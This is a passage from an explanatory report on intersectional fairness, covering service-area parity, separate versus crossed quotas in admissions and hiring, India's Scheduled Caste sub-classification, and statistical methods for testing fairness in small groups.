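| American Indian | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 13.5 | 5.5 |
| Pacific Islander | 2.1 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 8.7 |

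Parity for seven groups raises every group's median distance by more than half, and it doubles the median for Pacific Islanders. The service areas break into scattered pieces, and seven of the 78 offices end up with nobody to serve. With three groups, every median is lower than with seven, and only three offices have nobody to serve.

Parity carries over from a finer partition to a coarser one, so every plan that works for seven groups also works for three. Merging groups therefore can never raise the lowest achievable average distance, but it can lengthen trips for some groups. The 90th-percentile distance for Asian residents, for example, rises slightly, from 14.3 to 14.8 km.

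Minimising the square of the distance gives more weight to very long trips. With seven groups, this cuts the 90th-percentile distance for Black residents from 18.4 to 12.5 km but raises their median from 3.4 to 6.0 km.

Ryzhov and colleagues suggest that policymakers could use such figures to decide which groups to include, leaving out any that would require too much travel to represent. Pacific Islanders make up only 0.11% of the region's population, so an office serving 10,000 people would need 11 of them, and it seems unreasonable to send people across the valley for that. As a general rule, though, this approach is seriously flawed because it would tend to exclude the most segregated groups, for whom integration matters most. Those groups live furthest from everyone else, so parity for them requires the most travel.

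The study doesn't include gender. Splitting each racial group by gender would probably add little travel, because men and women of the same race mostly live in the same places.

Much of the burden comes from demanding exact parity. In *Redrawing attendance boundaries to promote racial and ethnic diversity in elementary schools*, Gillani, Beeferman and colleagues (2023) instead simulated new boundaries for 98 US school districts, reducing segregation as far as they could without making any family's trip more than 50% longer or any school more than 15% larger. The median district would become 14% less segregated, and about a fifth of pupils would have to change schools, but travel times would fall slightly on average.

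They used only two groups, white and non-white, partly because detailed local data on race are reliable. They acknowledge that this can miss other patterns, such as white and Asian pupils attending school together but apart from Black and Hispanic pupils. For example, a hypothetical district has two schools, one with 60 white and 40 Asian pupils and the other with 60 white and 40 Black pupils. The two-group measure shows no segregation in this district, although no Asian pupil shares a school with a Black pupil.

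### When groups need different services

A planner with several services also has to consider who benefits from which. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, studied 3,375 homeless households in one US metropolitan area. They used estimates of each household's chance of not returning to homeless services within two years after each of three kinds of help. Transitional housing lasts up to two years and includes intensive support, rapid rehousing provides a rented home for six months, and emergency shelter provides a bed for a month or two. The table shows how often each service was best.

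| | Transitional housing | Rapid rehousing | Emergency shelter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black women | 46% | 46% | 8% |
| White women | 34% | 62% | 4% |
| Black men | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| White men | 80% | 14% | 6% |

A planner who looked only at race would miss the large differences between women and men. But gender is partly a proxy for having children. Transitional housing was best for 70% of single women without children and only 15% of those with children. The planner should therefore divide households by whether they include children when matching people with services, even if race and gender are the right groups for a discrimination test.

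Even after the groups are chosen, which group an allocation favours can depend on the baseline. For each household, the improvement over its worst service plus the shortfall from its best service equals the difference between best and worst. This difference was 2.9 percentage points larger for Black men than for white men, so Black men had more to gain from a good match. Under the services that caseworkers assigned, Black men's improvement was 2 points larger than white men's, but their shortfall was also 0.9 points larger. The allocation therefore favours Black men when measured by improvement and white men when measured by shortfall.

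Making access to services fairer across crossed groups does little to worsen overall outcomes when the services differ little in their effects. In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) designed rules for assigning unemployed people in Switzerland to training programmes, using age, qualifications and past earnings. They wanted Swiss men, Swiss women, foreign men and foreign women to get each programme at similar rates. Their main adjustment compares people's age, qualifications and earnings with those of others in their own group. It helped reduce the link between group and programme from 0.27 to 0.08, on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1. Expected employment stayed at about 17.9 months out of the next 31.

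This isn't surprising, because sending everyone to a computer course would have produced almost the same result. Still, about 5% of people lost an average of one to two months of expected employment, and another 5% gained about as much. Both sets were mostly older workers with low past earnings. The researchers ignored limits on the number of places, and those limits would make fairness harder to achieve in practice.

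### Priority categories

Many public services rank people by category, such as families before single adults, rather than minimising a disparity measure. The choice of categories can create gaps between groups that aren't used in the ranking. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, illustrate this with shelter data from a large North American city. If the city can house only 5% of the people in its shelters and puts families first, 5.5% of refugee claimants get housing, compared with 4.4% of everyone else. Refugee claimants have a better chance only because a larger share of them are in families.

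Moon and Guha point out that the gap looks small to an official, at about one percentage point, but to someone waiting for a home, refugees appear to have a 26% better chance. Giving 70% of the homes to families and 30% to single adults would halve this advantage to 13%. They also warn that under strict ranking, relative gaps can become extreme when resources are scarce. In their example, though, the relative gap stops growing once there are too few homes for all the families, because it then depends only on the share of each group who are in families.

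Whether the gap between refugees and others is unfair depends on why the city gives families priority. If families need housing more urgently, the gap may be an acceptable side effect. If the city prioritizes them mainly out of habit, the gap is a good reason to reconsider the categories.

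## How the partition changes who is admitted or hired

Dividing each race by gender changed which New York schools got money for a calculus teacher. When colleges and employers choose between people, they often start from a score, such as an exam mark or an interview rating. If some groups score lower because of disadvantage or biased assessors, a college that wants a representative intake can add points to those groups' scores. The simplest scheme adds some points for being Black and some for being a woman, so Black women get both.

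Carvalho, Pradelski and Williams proved in *Affirmative Action with Multidimensional Identities* (2025) that schemes treating race and gender separately almost never give every intersectional group its share of the places, whereas taking the top scorers from each intersectional group always does.

### Two adjustments for four groups

Suppose a college accepts a fraction $\alpha$ of its applicants and wants to accept the same fraction of each group. Let $c_g$ be the score that exactly a fraction $\alpha$ of group $g$ exceeds. If the college accepts 10% of applicants, $c_g$ is the group's 90th percentile. The college meets its goal only if every group's $c_g$ equals the admission threshold $t$ after the adjustments.

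1. White men get no extra points, so $t = c_{\text{white men}}$.
2. White women must gain $c_{\text{white men}} - c_{\text{white women}}$ points. This fixes the bonus for women.
3. Black men must gain $c_{\text{white men}} - c_{\text{Black men}}$ points. This fixes the bonus for Black applicants.
4. Black women get both bonuses, and the college has nothing left to adjust. They land on the threshold only if

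$$c_{\text{Black women}} - c_{\text{Black men}} - c_{\text{white women}} + c_{\text{white men}} = 0$$

The left side is the interaction term from the discussion of compounded disadvantages, computed on scores instead of hiring rates. Carvalho and colleagues call the condition *independence across identity dimensions*. It requires that the number of points that brings Black women level with white women at the cutoff also brings Black men level with white men. If the college multiplies scores instead of adding points, the same multiplier must work for both women and men. The proof also covers other adjustments, as long as they can turn any score into any other and applying two of them in either order gives the same result.

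"Almost never" has a technical meaning here. If a population violates the condition, so do all populations close enough to it, and if a population satisfies the condition, an arbitrarily small change can make it violate it. On its own this is a weak result, because two measured quantities are hardly ever exactly equal. Carvalho and colleagues also proved that when a population violates the condition, separate adjustments always leave some minimum gap from proportional shares, but that gap could be tiny, so the size of the interaction is what matters in practice.

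Selecting separately within each combination of race and gender requires no formula for bonuses. A college that accepts half its applicants takes the top half of the Black women, the top half of the Black men, and so on. The same method works for any other feasible target, such as giving one group 90% of its share. Each additional two-category attribute doubles the number of groups, but a college that tries to save effort by adding up the bonuses for the parts of even one combination will generally miss the target again.

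Separate adjustments also fail in a model where scores can change. People may study harder if they think they have a chance of getting in, and Carvalho and colleagues account for this by extending an earlier model in which people first decide whether to acquire skills and then compete for places.

### How a bonus can leave Black men worse off

In their numerical example, a tenth of the applicants are Black, half of the applicants of each race are women, and the college has places for half of all applicants. Scores in every group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the averages differ. The college achieves parity by race and by gender by giving women 0.925 extra points and Black applicants 0.375.

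| | Average score | Accepted, no adjustment | Accepted, separate bonuses | Accepted, top half of each group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black men | 0.25 | 42% | 37% | 50% |
| Black women | 0 | 32% | 63% | 50% |
| White men | 1 | 71% | 52% | 50% |
| White women | 0 | 32% | 49% | 50% |

Black men's acceptance rate falls even though they get a bonus. The number of places hasn't changed, so when many applicants gain points, the threshold has to rise, in this case from about 0.46 to about 0.96. A Black man gains 0.375 points but needs 0.5 more to get in, which leaves him 0.125 points worse off.

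Nearly all of that rise comes from the bonus for women, because women are half of the applicants. By itself, the bonus for women would raise the threshold to about 0.93 and cut Black men's acceptance rate to 25%. The bonus for Black applicants makes up part of that loss, but the college stops increasing it once half of all Black applicants get in, and that half includes the 63% of Black women who are accepted.

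Separate bonuses fail here because the independence condition does not hold. When the college accepts half of each group, $c_g$ is the group's average. Separate bonuses would work if Black women averaged 0.25 + 0 − 1 = −0.75, but they average 0, so the college is compensating them for a double disadvantage that they do not have in this example. Separate bonuses can also admit too few Black women. If Black women averaged −1.5, a disadvantage larger than the sum of the other two, bonuses that equalized the other three groups' acceptance rates would admit only about 24% of Black women.

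An admissions office that reports its results separately by race and by gender would see about 50% in every row and conclude that it had nothing left to correct. Carvalho and colleagues believe most organisations report this way, though they say they know of no systematic evidence for this.

Few US institutions could legally use either scheme as it stands. The Supreme Court ruled race-based college admissions unlawful in 2023, and Title VII bars employers from using separate cutoff scores for different groups. Carvalho and colleagues examine whether affirmative action can do what its designers intend, and take no position on whether it is a good idea.

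### Minimum quotas and biased employers

Many organisations set minimum numbers for each group instead of adjusting scores. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi, 2022) models how such quotas affect the value an employer gets from the people it hires. In the model, true values are spread the same way in every group, but the employer sees a discounted version. If it multiplies women's value by 0.9 and Black candidates' value by 0.8, a Black woman worth 100 appears to be worth 72. The employer hires the people who look best, subject to the quotas. The paper compares the true value of the people hired with the highest true value the employer could have obtained.

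Their best-known figure is for an employer so biased that it sees almost no value in women or Black candidates. An invented example shows where the figure comes from. In it, 400 candidates, 100 from each group, compete for 200 jobs. The candidates' true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the two biases are equally strong.

| Quotas | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Share of possible value |
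| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 83% |
| At least 100 women and 100 Black people | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 67% |
| At least 67 women and 67 Black people | 100 | 33 | 33 | 34 | 89% |
| At least 50 from each crossed group | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100% |

In the second row, the quotas match the population exactly, and the result is worse than having no quotas. A Black woman counts towards both quotas, so by hiring 100 Black women the employer meets both and keeps 100 jobs for white men. The gerrymandering classifier did the opposite, accepting all the Black men and white women and no one else. Lower quotas do better because they leave room for some white women and Black men. Mehrotra and colleagues proved that in this setting, as the bias becomes extreme, no pair of quotas on single attributes can achieve more than 8/9 of the possible value.

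The loss is much smaller when the bias is milder. The 8/9 bound does not apply once either multiplier exceeds about 0.07. If each bias halves a person's apparent value, the quotas in the second row lead the employer to hire about 56 white men, 56 Black women, 44 white women and 44 Black men, and it gets 99.6% of the possible value. An employer who cares only about the quality of its staff therefore has little reason to set quotas for each combination of race and gender unless its recruiters are very prejudiced, although the white women and Black men who miss out may still want such quotas.

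Crossed quotas recover almost all of the value at any level of bias, provided there are enough candidates. Mehrotra and colleagues set each group's minimum close to its share of the pool, a little lower for large groups and a little higher for small ones to allow for chance. This works because bias doesn't change the order of candidates within a group. The employer still picks the best of the Black women, and its only mistake is to pick too few of them. The quotas correct that number, and nobody needs to measure the bias.

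Crossed quotas also make it easier to compute a selection, because each person counts towards only one quota and a pool of 1,000 candidates has at most 1,000 groups with anybody in them. When people can count towards several quotas at once and there are many attributes, even checking whether all the quotas can be met may be intractable.

All of this assumes that true value has the same distribution in every group. If unequal schooling has left candidates in some groups less prepared for the job, proportional quotas lower the average value of the employer's hires, so the argument for them has to be about fairness.

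### Why dividing works where quotas fail

Separate adjustments for race and gender would succeed in this model if they took a different form. A quota for women has the same effect as adding a fixed bonus to every woman's apparent value, just large enough to fill the quota, but the biases multiply. With multipliers of 0.9 and 0.8, four candidates with a true value of 50, one from each group, would have apparent values of 50, 45, 40 and 36.

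| | Apparent value | Bonus needed | Bonus received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White man | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| White woman | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Black man | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Black woman | 36 | 14 | 15 |

Quotas that treat the first three candidates correctly give the Black woman one point too many. If the employer instead divides women's apparent values by 0.9 and Black candidates' by 0.8, her value rises from 36 to exactly 50, and the other candidates also end up at 50. Carvalho and colleagues point out that this makes the model one of the exceptions to their theorem. The independence condition holds for ratios but not for differences. Mehrotra and colleagues show that quotas on single attributes could recover nearly all the value if the biases took off a fixed number of points instead of a percentage.

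So separate treatment can work if it has the same form as the bias. But an employer who knew its recruiters undervalued women by exactly 10% could probably fix the problem in other ways. Crossed quotas require only a count of the candidates in each group.

### When candidates become complements

Counting women and minority candidates separately has another side effect. *Diversity Preferences and Affirmative Action* (Çelebi, 2024) illustrates it with an institution that has four places to fill. The institution wants two men and two women, and also two people from underrepresented groups and two from overrepresented ones. Six equally qualified people apply: two minority men, one minority woman, one majority man and two majority women.

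The institution can meet its targets by taking one person of each kind, or by taking the two minority men and the two majority women. If the majority man withdraws, only the second option is left, so the minority woman cannot get in. This is unusual, because when a competitor drops out, everyone else's chances normally stay the same or improve.

Economists would call these two candidates *complements*, like left and right shoes. Çelebi proved that complements always arise if an institution judges diversity only by separate totals for two or more attributes and wants at least one person from every group on each attribute. They do not arise if the institution values each crossed group separately and each further member adds less than the last.

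This matters for centralised admissions systems that look for a *stable matching*, one in which no applicant and school would both prefer each other to the match they got. In the usual procedure, applicants first apply to their favourite school. Each school holds on to the applicants it likes best and rejects the rest, who then apply elsewhere. This works because a school never later wants back an applicant it rejected.

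With complements, a school can later want an applicant it has already rejected. Suppose the minority woman applies before the majority man does, so the school rejects her and holds the other four. Another school then turns him down, and he applies. If both have strong scores, the school would now like to take them both, but the procedure has already sent her elsewhere.

Separate totals for race and gender also help whichever group already has power. If majority men, majority women, minority men and minority women are equally numerous, each group holds a quarter of the seats in a representative body. Çelebi shows that majority men could instead take half the seats, give the other half to minority women, and still report perfect balance by race and by gender. In the company reports Çelebi compares, Apple gave separate totals, which could not reveal such an imbalance, while Google gave the percentages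 of men and women within each race.

### Party lists in Belgium and the Netherlands

Something close to this has happened in politics. Carvalho and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Celis and colleagues of how parties in Belgium and the Netherlands chose candidates under separate quotas for women and for ethnic minorities. More minority women than minority men won places, which Celis and colleagues attributed to party leaders trying to satisfy both quotas at once. In Çelebi's account of their argument, a young minority woman "complements" a mostly white and male list by making the party look representative while displacing few incumbents.

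In the Dutch parliament in 2013, white men and minority women had more than their share of seats, and white women and minority men had less. Carvalho and colleagues proved that from such a starting point, separate adjustments for gender and minority status cannot bring all four groups closer to their shares. To gain seats, white women need a bonus for women, and minority men need a bonus for minorities, each large enough to outweigh the rise in the selection threshold. Minority women would receive both bonuses and move further above their share.

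Separate quotas do not generally favour minority women. Where minority women start with the fewest places, counting them twice helps correct the imbalance, and separate quotas may be a reasonable first step. The Dutch figures suggest that such quotas need revising once they have worked.

### Women's places within India's caste quotas

India has long combined caste and gender quotas. It reserves shares of government jobs for disadvantaged groups, including the *Scheduled Castes*, castes that have suffered severe discrimination and are listed under the constitution. It also reserves a certain number of posts for women within each caste category and within the open posts that anyone can win.

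Setting quotas for each combination of caste and gender did not prevent problems, because the rules also have to say who may compete for which post. Under a procedure the Supreme Court set out in 1995, candidates from the reserved castes could compete for open posts, including those for women, only if their scores were among the highest overall. With two open posts, for example, they had to be in the top two.

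Çelebi gives an example with three posts: one open to anyone, one open to women of any caste, and one open only to women from the reserved castes. The last two columns differ only in the score of a man who doesn't get a post in either case.

| Candidate | Score | Result if the reserved-caste man scores 3 | Result if he scores 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Man, general | 6 | Open post | Open post |
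| Man, reserved caste | 3 or 5 | No job | No job |
| Woman, reserved caste | 4 | Open post for women | Caste post for women |
| Woman, reserved caste | 2 | Caste post for women | No job |
| Woman, general | 1 | No job | Open post for women |

When he scores 5, he pushes the woman who scored 4 out of the top two. She can no longer compete for the open women's post, so that post goes to the general-category woman who scored 1. The woman who scored 2 gets no post, though she would have won the open women's post by hiding her caste. Çelebi proved that no consistent set of preferences could produce these choices. The procedure led to hundreds of court cases before India abandoned it in 2020.

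A related problem arose in Brazil, where universities reserved places for students who qualified by both race and income, by race only, and by income only. A poor student who also qualified by race had to compete for the places meant for people who qualified on both, and she could be rejected even if her score was higher than that of someone admitted to an income-only place. Two economists proposed letting such students compete for any place that one of their attributes would qualify them for, and Brazil later adopted this remedy. Putting each person in exactly one group is useful for measuring fairness, but it can be harmful when it limits which places a person may apply for.

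### Subdividing the Scheduled Castes

The Scheduled Castes are a large and varied group, and some states have argued that the better-off castes among them take most of the reserved places. In 1975 Punjab set aside half of its Scheduled Caste quota for two castes, the Balmikis and the Mazhabi Sikhs. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled in a case from Andhra Pradesh that states could not subdivide the Scheduled Castes, and a high court then struck down Punjab's scheme.

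On 1 August 2024 the Supreme Court reversed its position by six votes to one. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Sub-Classification Within Reserved Categories*, Chief Justice Chandrachud reasoned that equality means treating similarly placed people alike, and that the castes on the list are not similarly placed. The ruling allowed states to divide the listed castes into smaller groups, which this report calls a refinement.

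Under the ruling, a state must show with data that the castes it singles out are more disadvantaged and inadequately represented, and courts can review its decision. Counting posts may not be enough to show inadequate representation, since one caste might hold the senior posts and another the junior ones. The state cannot give all the reserved places to only some of the castes. It also cannot give every caste its own quota, because castes with similar disadvantages belong in the same group.

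The Indian court allows a group to be split only where there is evidence of a difference. This is a more useful answer to the worry about endless splitting than Judge Wangelin gave in *DeGraffenreid*, when he refused to combine any grounds. But it requires judges and officials to argue about the data each time.

Justice Trivedi dissented because she thought the question was not for the states to decide. The president draws up the list, only Parliament can change it, and in her view it creates a single class. Justice Gavai, in the majority, wanted states to go further and exclude better-off Scheduled Caste families, which would divide people by both caste and wealth.

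Several states have since subdivided their Scheduled Caste reservations. Haryana's chief minister told the state assembly on 14 November 2024 that its subdivision would take effect that afternoon, The Wire reported. Telangana followed on 14 April 2025 with a law that covers both jobs and education. The News Minute's *Telangana notifies SC sub-categorisation Act on Ambedkar Jayanti* reports that the state put 26 relatively better-off communities, about 34% of its Scheduled Caste population, in a third group with a 5% reservation. In a recruitment round for 20 jobs, 5% is one post, which cannot be split between women and men.

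Maharashtra has been slower. At the end of June 2026, its chief minister said the government was inviting objections to a committee's report and had not made a final decision, according to The Pioneer's *SC sub-categorisation only after talks* (2026).

Karnataka has subdivided its Scheduled Caste quota and tried to raise it from 15% to 17%, while raising the Scheduled Tribe quota from 3% to 7%. In October 2026 the state's high court struck down the increases because they took total reservations past a 50% ceiling, as Deccan Chronicle's *Karnataka HC Strikes Down Enhanced SC/ST Quota Provisions, Cites 50% Ceiling* (2026) reports. The state has appealed, according to Prokerala's *K'taka govt moves SC against HC verdict quashing SC/ST reservation hike* (2026). The case is about the size of the quotas, but size affects what happens when a state divides them. If a state cannot enlarge the Scheduled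 Caste quota, every post it sets aside for the most disadvantaged castes is one that the other castes on the list can no longer count on.

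## How small a group can be and still be tested

Defining groups by more attributes at once exposes disparities that broader groups hide, but it also leaves fewer people in each group. In a small enough group, a tester cannot tell whether a poor result reflects unfair treatment or chance.

### How quickly groups multiply

Crossing $n$ attributes that each have two categories gives $2^n$ groups, and many attributes have more than two categories. Himmelreich and colleagues count the groups in a plausible European audit with three two-category attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities or localities. That gives $2^3 \times 3 \times 9 \times 12 = 2{,}592$ groups, without including age. With records on 10,000 people, the average group would have fewer than four members.

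Groups also differ greatly in size. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses data on 5,000 diabetes patients. Of these patients, 2,689 are women, 620 are women over 80, and only 6 are Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 combinations of gender, age and race or ethnicity, 8 have fewer than 10 patients and nearly half have fewer than 25.

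Comparing error rates takes even more people, because a true positive rate is calculated only from members who have the predicted property. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits models that predict clinical risks, simulated how often a test would detect a real 5-point gap in error rates. The test detected the gap 15% of the time with 1,000 patients per group, 73% with 8,000 and 88% with 12,000. Statisticians usually want at least 80%, which here takes about 10,000 patients per group. All 78 groups in the audit had fewer than 8,000. The median group had 308, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

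Detecting a 5-point gap between true positive rates of around 80% takes about 1,000 people with the condition in each group. If a tenth of patients have the condition, each group needs about 10,000 patients.

### Sampling error

Suppose a model is right about a share $m$ of the $n_G$ people in a group. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between this measured share and the model's true accuracy for the group, is

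$$\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n_G}}$$

Adding 1.64 standard errors to the measured accuracy gives the usual one-sided 95% upper limit. If measured accuracy is 67% in a group of 1,000, the standard error is 1.5 points and the upper limit is 69.4%, which rules out a true accuracy of 70%. In a group of 25, the standard error is 9.4 points and the upper limit is about 82%, so the true accuracy could be 70% or even 80%. A group needs at least 661 members for a measured accuracy of 67% to rule out a true accuracy of 70%.

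Detecting a large gap takes far fewer people. In an earlier invented example, an employer accepted half of all qualified applicants but none of the 20 qualified Black women. If each of them had an even chance of being accepted, all 20 would be rejected about once in a million times. The minimum group size therefore depends on how small a gap the tester wants to detect.

Comparing many small groups makes chance differences look like unfairness. Suppose a model is exactly 70% accurate for each of 32 groups, and the tester has 25 people from each. The gap between the highest and lowest measured accuracy would average about 38 percentage points.

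If each group is tested separately at the 5% level, a fair model that faces 2,592 tests will fail about 130 of them by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This puts the upper limit 4.1 standard errors above the estimate instead of 1.64. For the group of 1,000, the limit rises from 69.4% to about 73%, so the test no longer rules out 70%. Himmelreich and colleagues do not use this correction in their own tests and say that overlapping groups need more care. The correction remains valid when groups overlap, but it is stricter than necessary.

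Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, proved that any test for the single largest gap needs a random sample roughly proportional to the number of groups. They suggest testing the average gap among a worst-off fraction of the groups instead. The required sample then grows only with the square root of the number of groups. For 2,592 groups, that is about 51 times a constant that depends on the size of the gap. If the tester can choose whom to sample and can find two people from any group, the required sample no longer depends on the number of groups. However, the average can hide one very badly treated group, and the test shows whether there is a disparity, but not who suffers it.

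When a result is close to the pass mark, differences in the computer's arithmetic can change the verdict. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports audits of the same models under different numerical settings. The audits left out groups with fewer than 100 records, and for error rates they also required at least 30 people with the property and 30 without. The settings changed 6 of 17 verdicts when the 95% interval for the gap included the pass mark of 5 points, compared with none of 43 when it did not. The verdicts share records, so this contrast is only suggestive, but it is a good reason to publish intervals along with verdicts.

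### Weighting gaps by group size

Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by its share of the population, which makes the result much easier to estimate. If the group is a share $a$ of a sample of $N$ people, the standard error of the weighted gap is about

$$a\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{aN}} = \sqrt{\frac{a\,m(1-m)}{N}}$$

so it gets smaller as the group gets smaller. For 25 people in a sample of 5,000, weighting reduces the standard error from 9.4 points to 0.05. This precision is an illusion, however, because the tester has only multiplied an uncertain number by 0.005 and knows no more about those 25 people than before.

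A group whose share is below the tolerance has no protection, as with the cap that Němeček and colleagues used. Himmelreich and colleagues add that this share is usually the group's share of the data. Disadvantaged groups are often under-represented in the data, so a group that seems tiny to the tester may include many people.

They propose three requirements for a fairness measure. *Minimal justice* means the standard must not be lower for some groups, especially those that have faced discrimination, than for others. Weighting by size fails this requirement. *Consistent conceptualization* means the measure must apply the same idea of fairness throughout. Molina and Loiseau's condition fails this one because it measures equality but allows severe discrimination against a small enough number of people. *Incentive compatibility* means the measure must not reward people for avoiding data or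 for making predictions they know to be wrong. Statistical parity fails on wrong predictions, since a lender who knew exactly who would repay might still have to make some wrong decisions to equalize approval rates.

Weighting by size also fails the first part. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall but only 15% accurate for one group. If the group is 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the developer collects more data until the group is 20%, the weighted gap becomes 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 (the paper misprints this as 0.014). Overall accuracy would also fall to about 72%, which lowers the weighted gap to 0.11. A model that passed at a tolerance of 0.01 would still fail after the new data was added, even though its accuracy for the group had not changed.

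Himmelreich and colleagues checked this on real datasets by removing members of small groups and gradually putting them back. On census and bank data, the weighted gap grew for every small group as its members returned. On medical-spending and Titanic data, it grew for most of them, at least at first. An auditor could avoid the problem by using each group's share of the actual population, which does not change when a developer collects more records. That would remove the incentive but still give small groups less protection.

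### The optimist's test and the pessimist's test

To show that a measure can do better, Himmelreich and colleagues drop the comparison between groups and ask whether the model works well enough for everyone. An optimist presumes that the model is at least $c$ accurate for every group until the data show otherwise. A pessimist presumes the opposite. The highest $c$ that each can accept is

$$c_{\text{optimist}} = \min_G \left( m(G) + 1.64\sqrt{\tfrac{m(G)(1-m(G))}{n_G}} \right)$$

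$$c_{\text{pessimist}} = \min_G \left( m(G) - 1.64\sqrt{\tfrac{m(G)(1-m(G))}{n_G}} \right)$$

For a group of 1,000 with a measured accuracy of 67%, an optimistic estimate of the true accuracy is 69% and a pessimistic one is 65%. For a group of 25 with the same measured accuracy, the estimates are 82% and 52%.

Different groups therefore decide the two results. On the COMPAS data, the optimist's limit came from 1,563 Black men aged 25 to 45, and the pessimist's came from 6 Native American men of the same age. The model was right about the six men 94% of the time, but with so few of them the pessimist could accept only 79%. In a German credit dataset, a group of two young men brought the pessimist's limit down to 12%. (The accuracy figures include people on whom the models were trained, so they are probably too high.)

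Both tests formally hold every group to the same standard, but in practice the optimist's test protects small groups less, because a model can treat 25 people very badly before the data rule out good treatment. It can also discourage data collection, since more records may reveal a problem. This did not happen in the experiments, where the optimist's limit mostly rose with more data, probably because the models also improved. The pessimist's test gives developers a clear reason to collect more data about small groups, but it may also reject a good model because there are too few records to show that it is good. Himmelreich and colleagues think the choice should depend on the risks of using the model. The pessimist's test makes sense for something like a cancer screening tool, where a mistake can kill someone.

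Switching from equality to sufficiency also has a drawback. A model that is 99% accurate for men and 80% accurate for women passes at $c = 0.8$, although many people would call it unfair.

### Size-adaptive testing

The standard error formula is unreliable in very small groups. If a model is right about both members of a group of two, then $m(1-m) = 0$, and the formula implies no uncertainty. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by switching methods according to the size of the group.

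They compare a group's acceptance rate, $p$, with the rate among everyone else, $q$. The tester first counts the accepted and rejected people inside the group and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, the tester uses the ordinary large-sample method, known as a Wald test, and reports a violation when the gap is more than 1.96 times

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_{\text{group}}} + \frac{q(1-q)}{n_{\text{rest}}}}$$

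If any count is below 30, the tester uses a Bayesian method. The tester starts with a flat prior, which treats every set of rates as equally plausible and has the same effect as adding one imaginary person to each of the four counts. The tester then updates the prior with the real counts, draws many possible pairs of rates from the result, and computes the gap for each pair. The middle 95% of those gaps is the interval, and the tester reports a violation if the interval excludes zero.

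The table shows both kinds of interval for a model trained on the Adult income data. Gaps are in percentage points, and a negative gap means the model predicts a high income less often for the group than for everyone else.

| Group | People | Large-sample interval | Bayesian interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Girls under 18, race "Other" | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to +48.8 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to +4.1 | −17.6 to +17.6 |
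| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

Under the large-sample method, data on two teenagers count as near-certain proof of a 20-point disadvantage. The Bayesian interval is correctly too wide to support any conclusion. With 210 people, the two methods nearly agree. The cutoff of 30 people is a rule of thumb, but the number of violations on the Adult data hardly changed for any cutoff from 10 to 1,000.

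The method also shows when a group is too small to test. If 30% of the population gets the unfavourable decision, the test finds a significant disadvantage in a group of 10 when at least 6 members get it. If half the population gets it, at least 9 of the 10 must. If 90% get it, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, because 34 rejections out of 34 would not be statistically significant. Ferrara and colleagues call the sizes below such a limit the "no-power" zone. If an employer rejects nine in ten applicants for a job, this test cannot find a significant disadvantage in a group of 30, even if all 30 are rejected.

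Ferrara and colleagues compared their size-adaptive test with a fixed rule that flags any gap over 10 points, using 20 random splits of the Adult and COMPAS data. For one small COMPAS group, the fixed rule found a violation in about half of the splits, depending on who happened to be in the test set, while the size-adaptive test found none. In large groups, the fixed rule also missed smaller gaps that were clearly not due to chance. No cutoff on gaps weighted by group size gave the same results as the size-adaptive test.

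The method is a clear improvement for small groups, but its definition of a violation is too strict for large ones. Any gap statistically distinguishable from zero counts as a violation, so with ten million records a gap of a tenth of a point would count. A sensible tester would also set a minimum gap that matters.

### Significant excess

A test that only says yes or no cannot rank two models that both fail. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns the interval into a score. If the interval for a group's gap runs from $\ell$ to $u$, the group's *significant excess* is

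$$\mathcal{E}(G) = \max(0,\ \ell,\ -u)$$

This is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. It is 9.7 points for Black people in the table above and zero for the 12 Asian and Pacific Islander men. A model's overall score is the average over all the groups.

The paper also introduces a training method, SAFER, based on the same idea. Ordinary fairness penalties push a model to close every gap in its training data, including gaps that are only noise.

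1. It counts the favourable decisions in each group, using a smooth substitute for yes-or-no decisions so that small changes to the model register.
2. It estimates how large a gap chance could produce in each group, using a likelihood-ratio test, which stays stable when counts are tiny.
3. It penalizes mainly the part of the gap above that amount. It holds the amount fixed during each update, so the model can't lower the penalty by making the estimate noisier.
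4. It adds a very small penalty for every group, because progress otherwise stalls once gaps get close to the limit.

The experiments measured gaps in true positive rates on five datasets. The table compares models trained to cut the average significant excess to half that of an ordinary model. Log loss measures how good the predicted probabilities are. Lower is better, and a model that gives everyone a probability of one half scores 0.693.

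| Dataset | Groups | Log loss, SAFER | Log loss, ordinary penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult (income) | 228 | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 35 | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| German credit | 32 | 0.535 | 0.536 |
| Taiwan credit | 285 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| US public health coverage | 71 | 0.520 | 0.522 |

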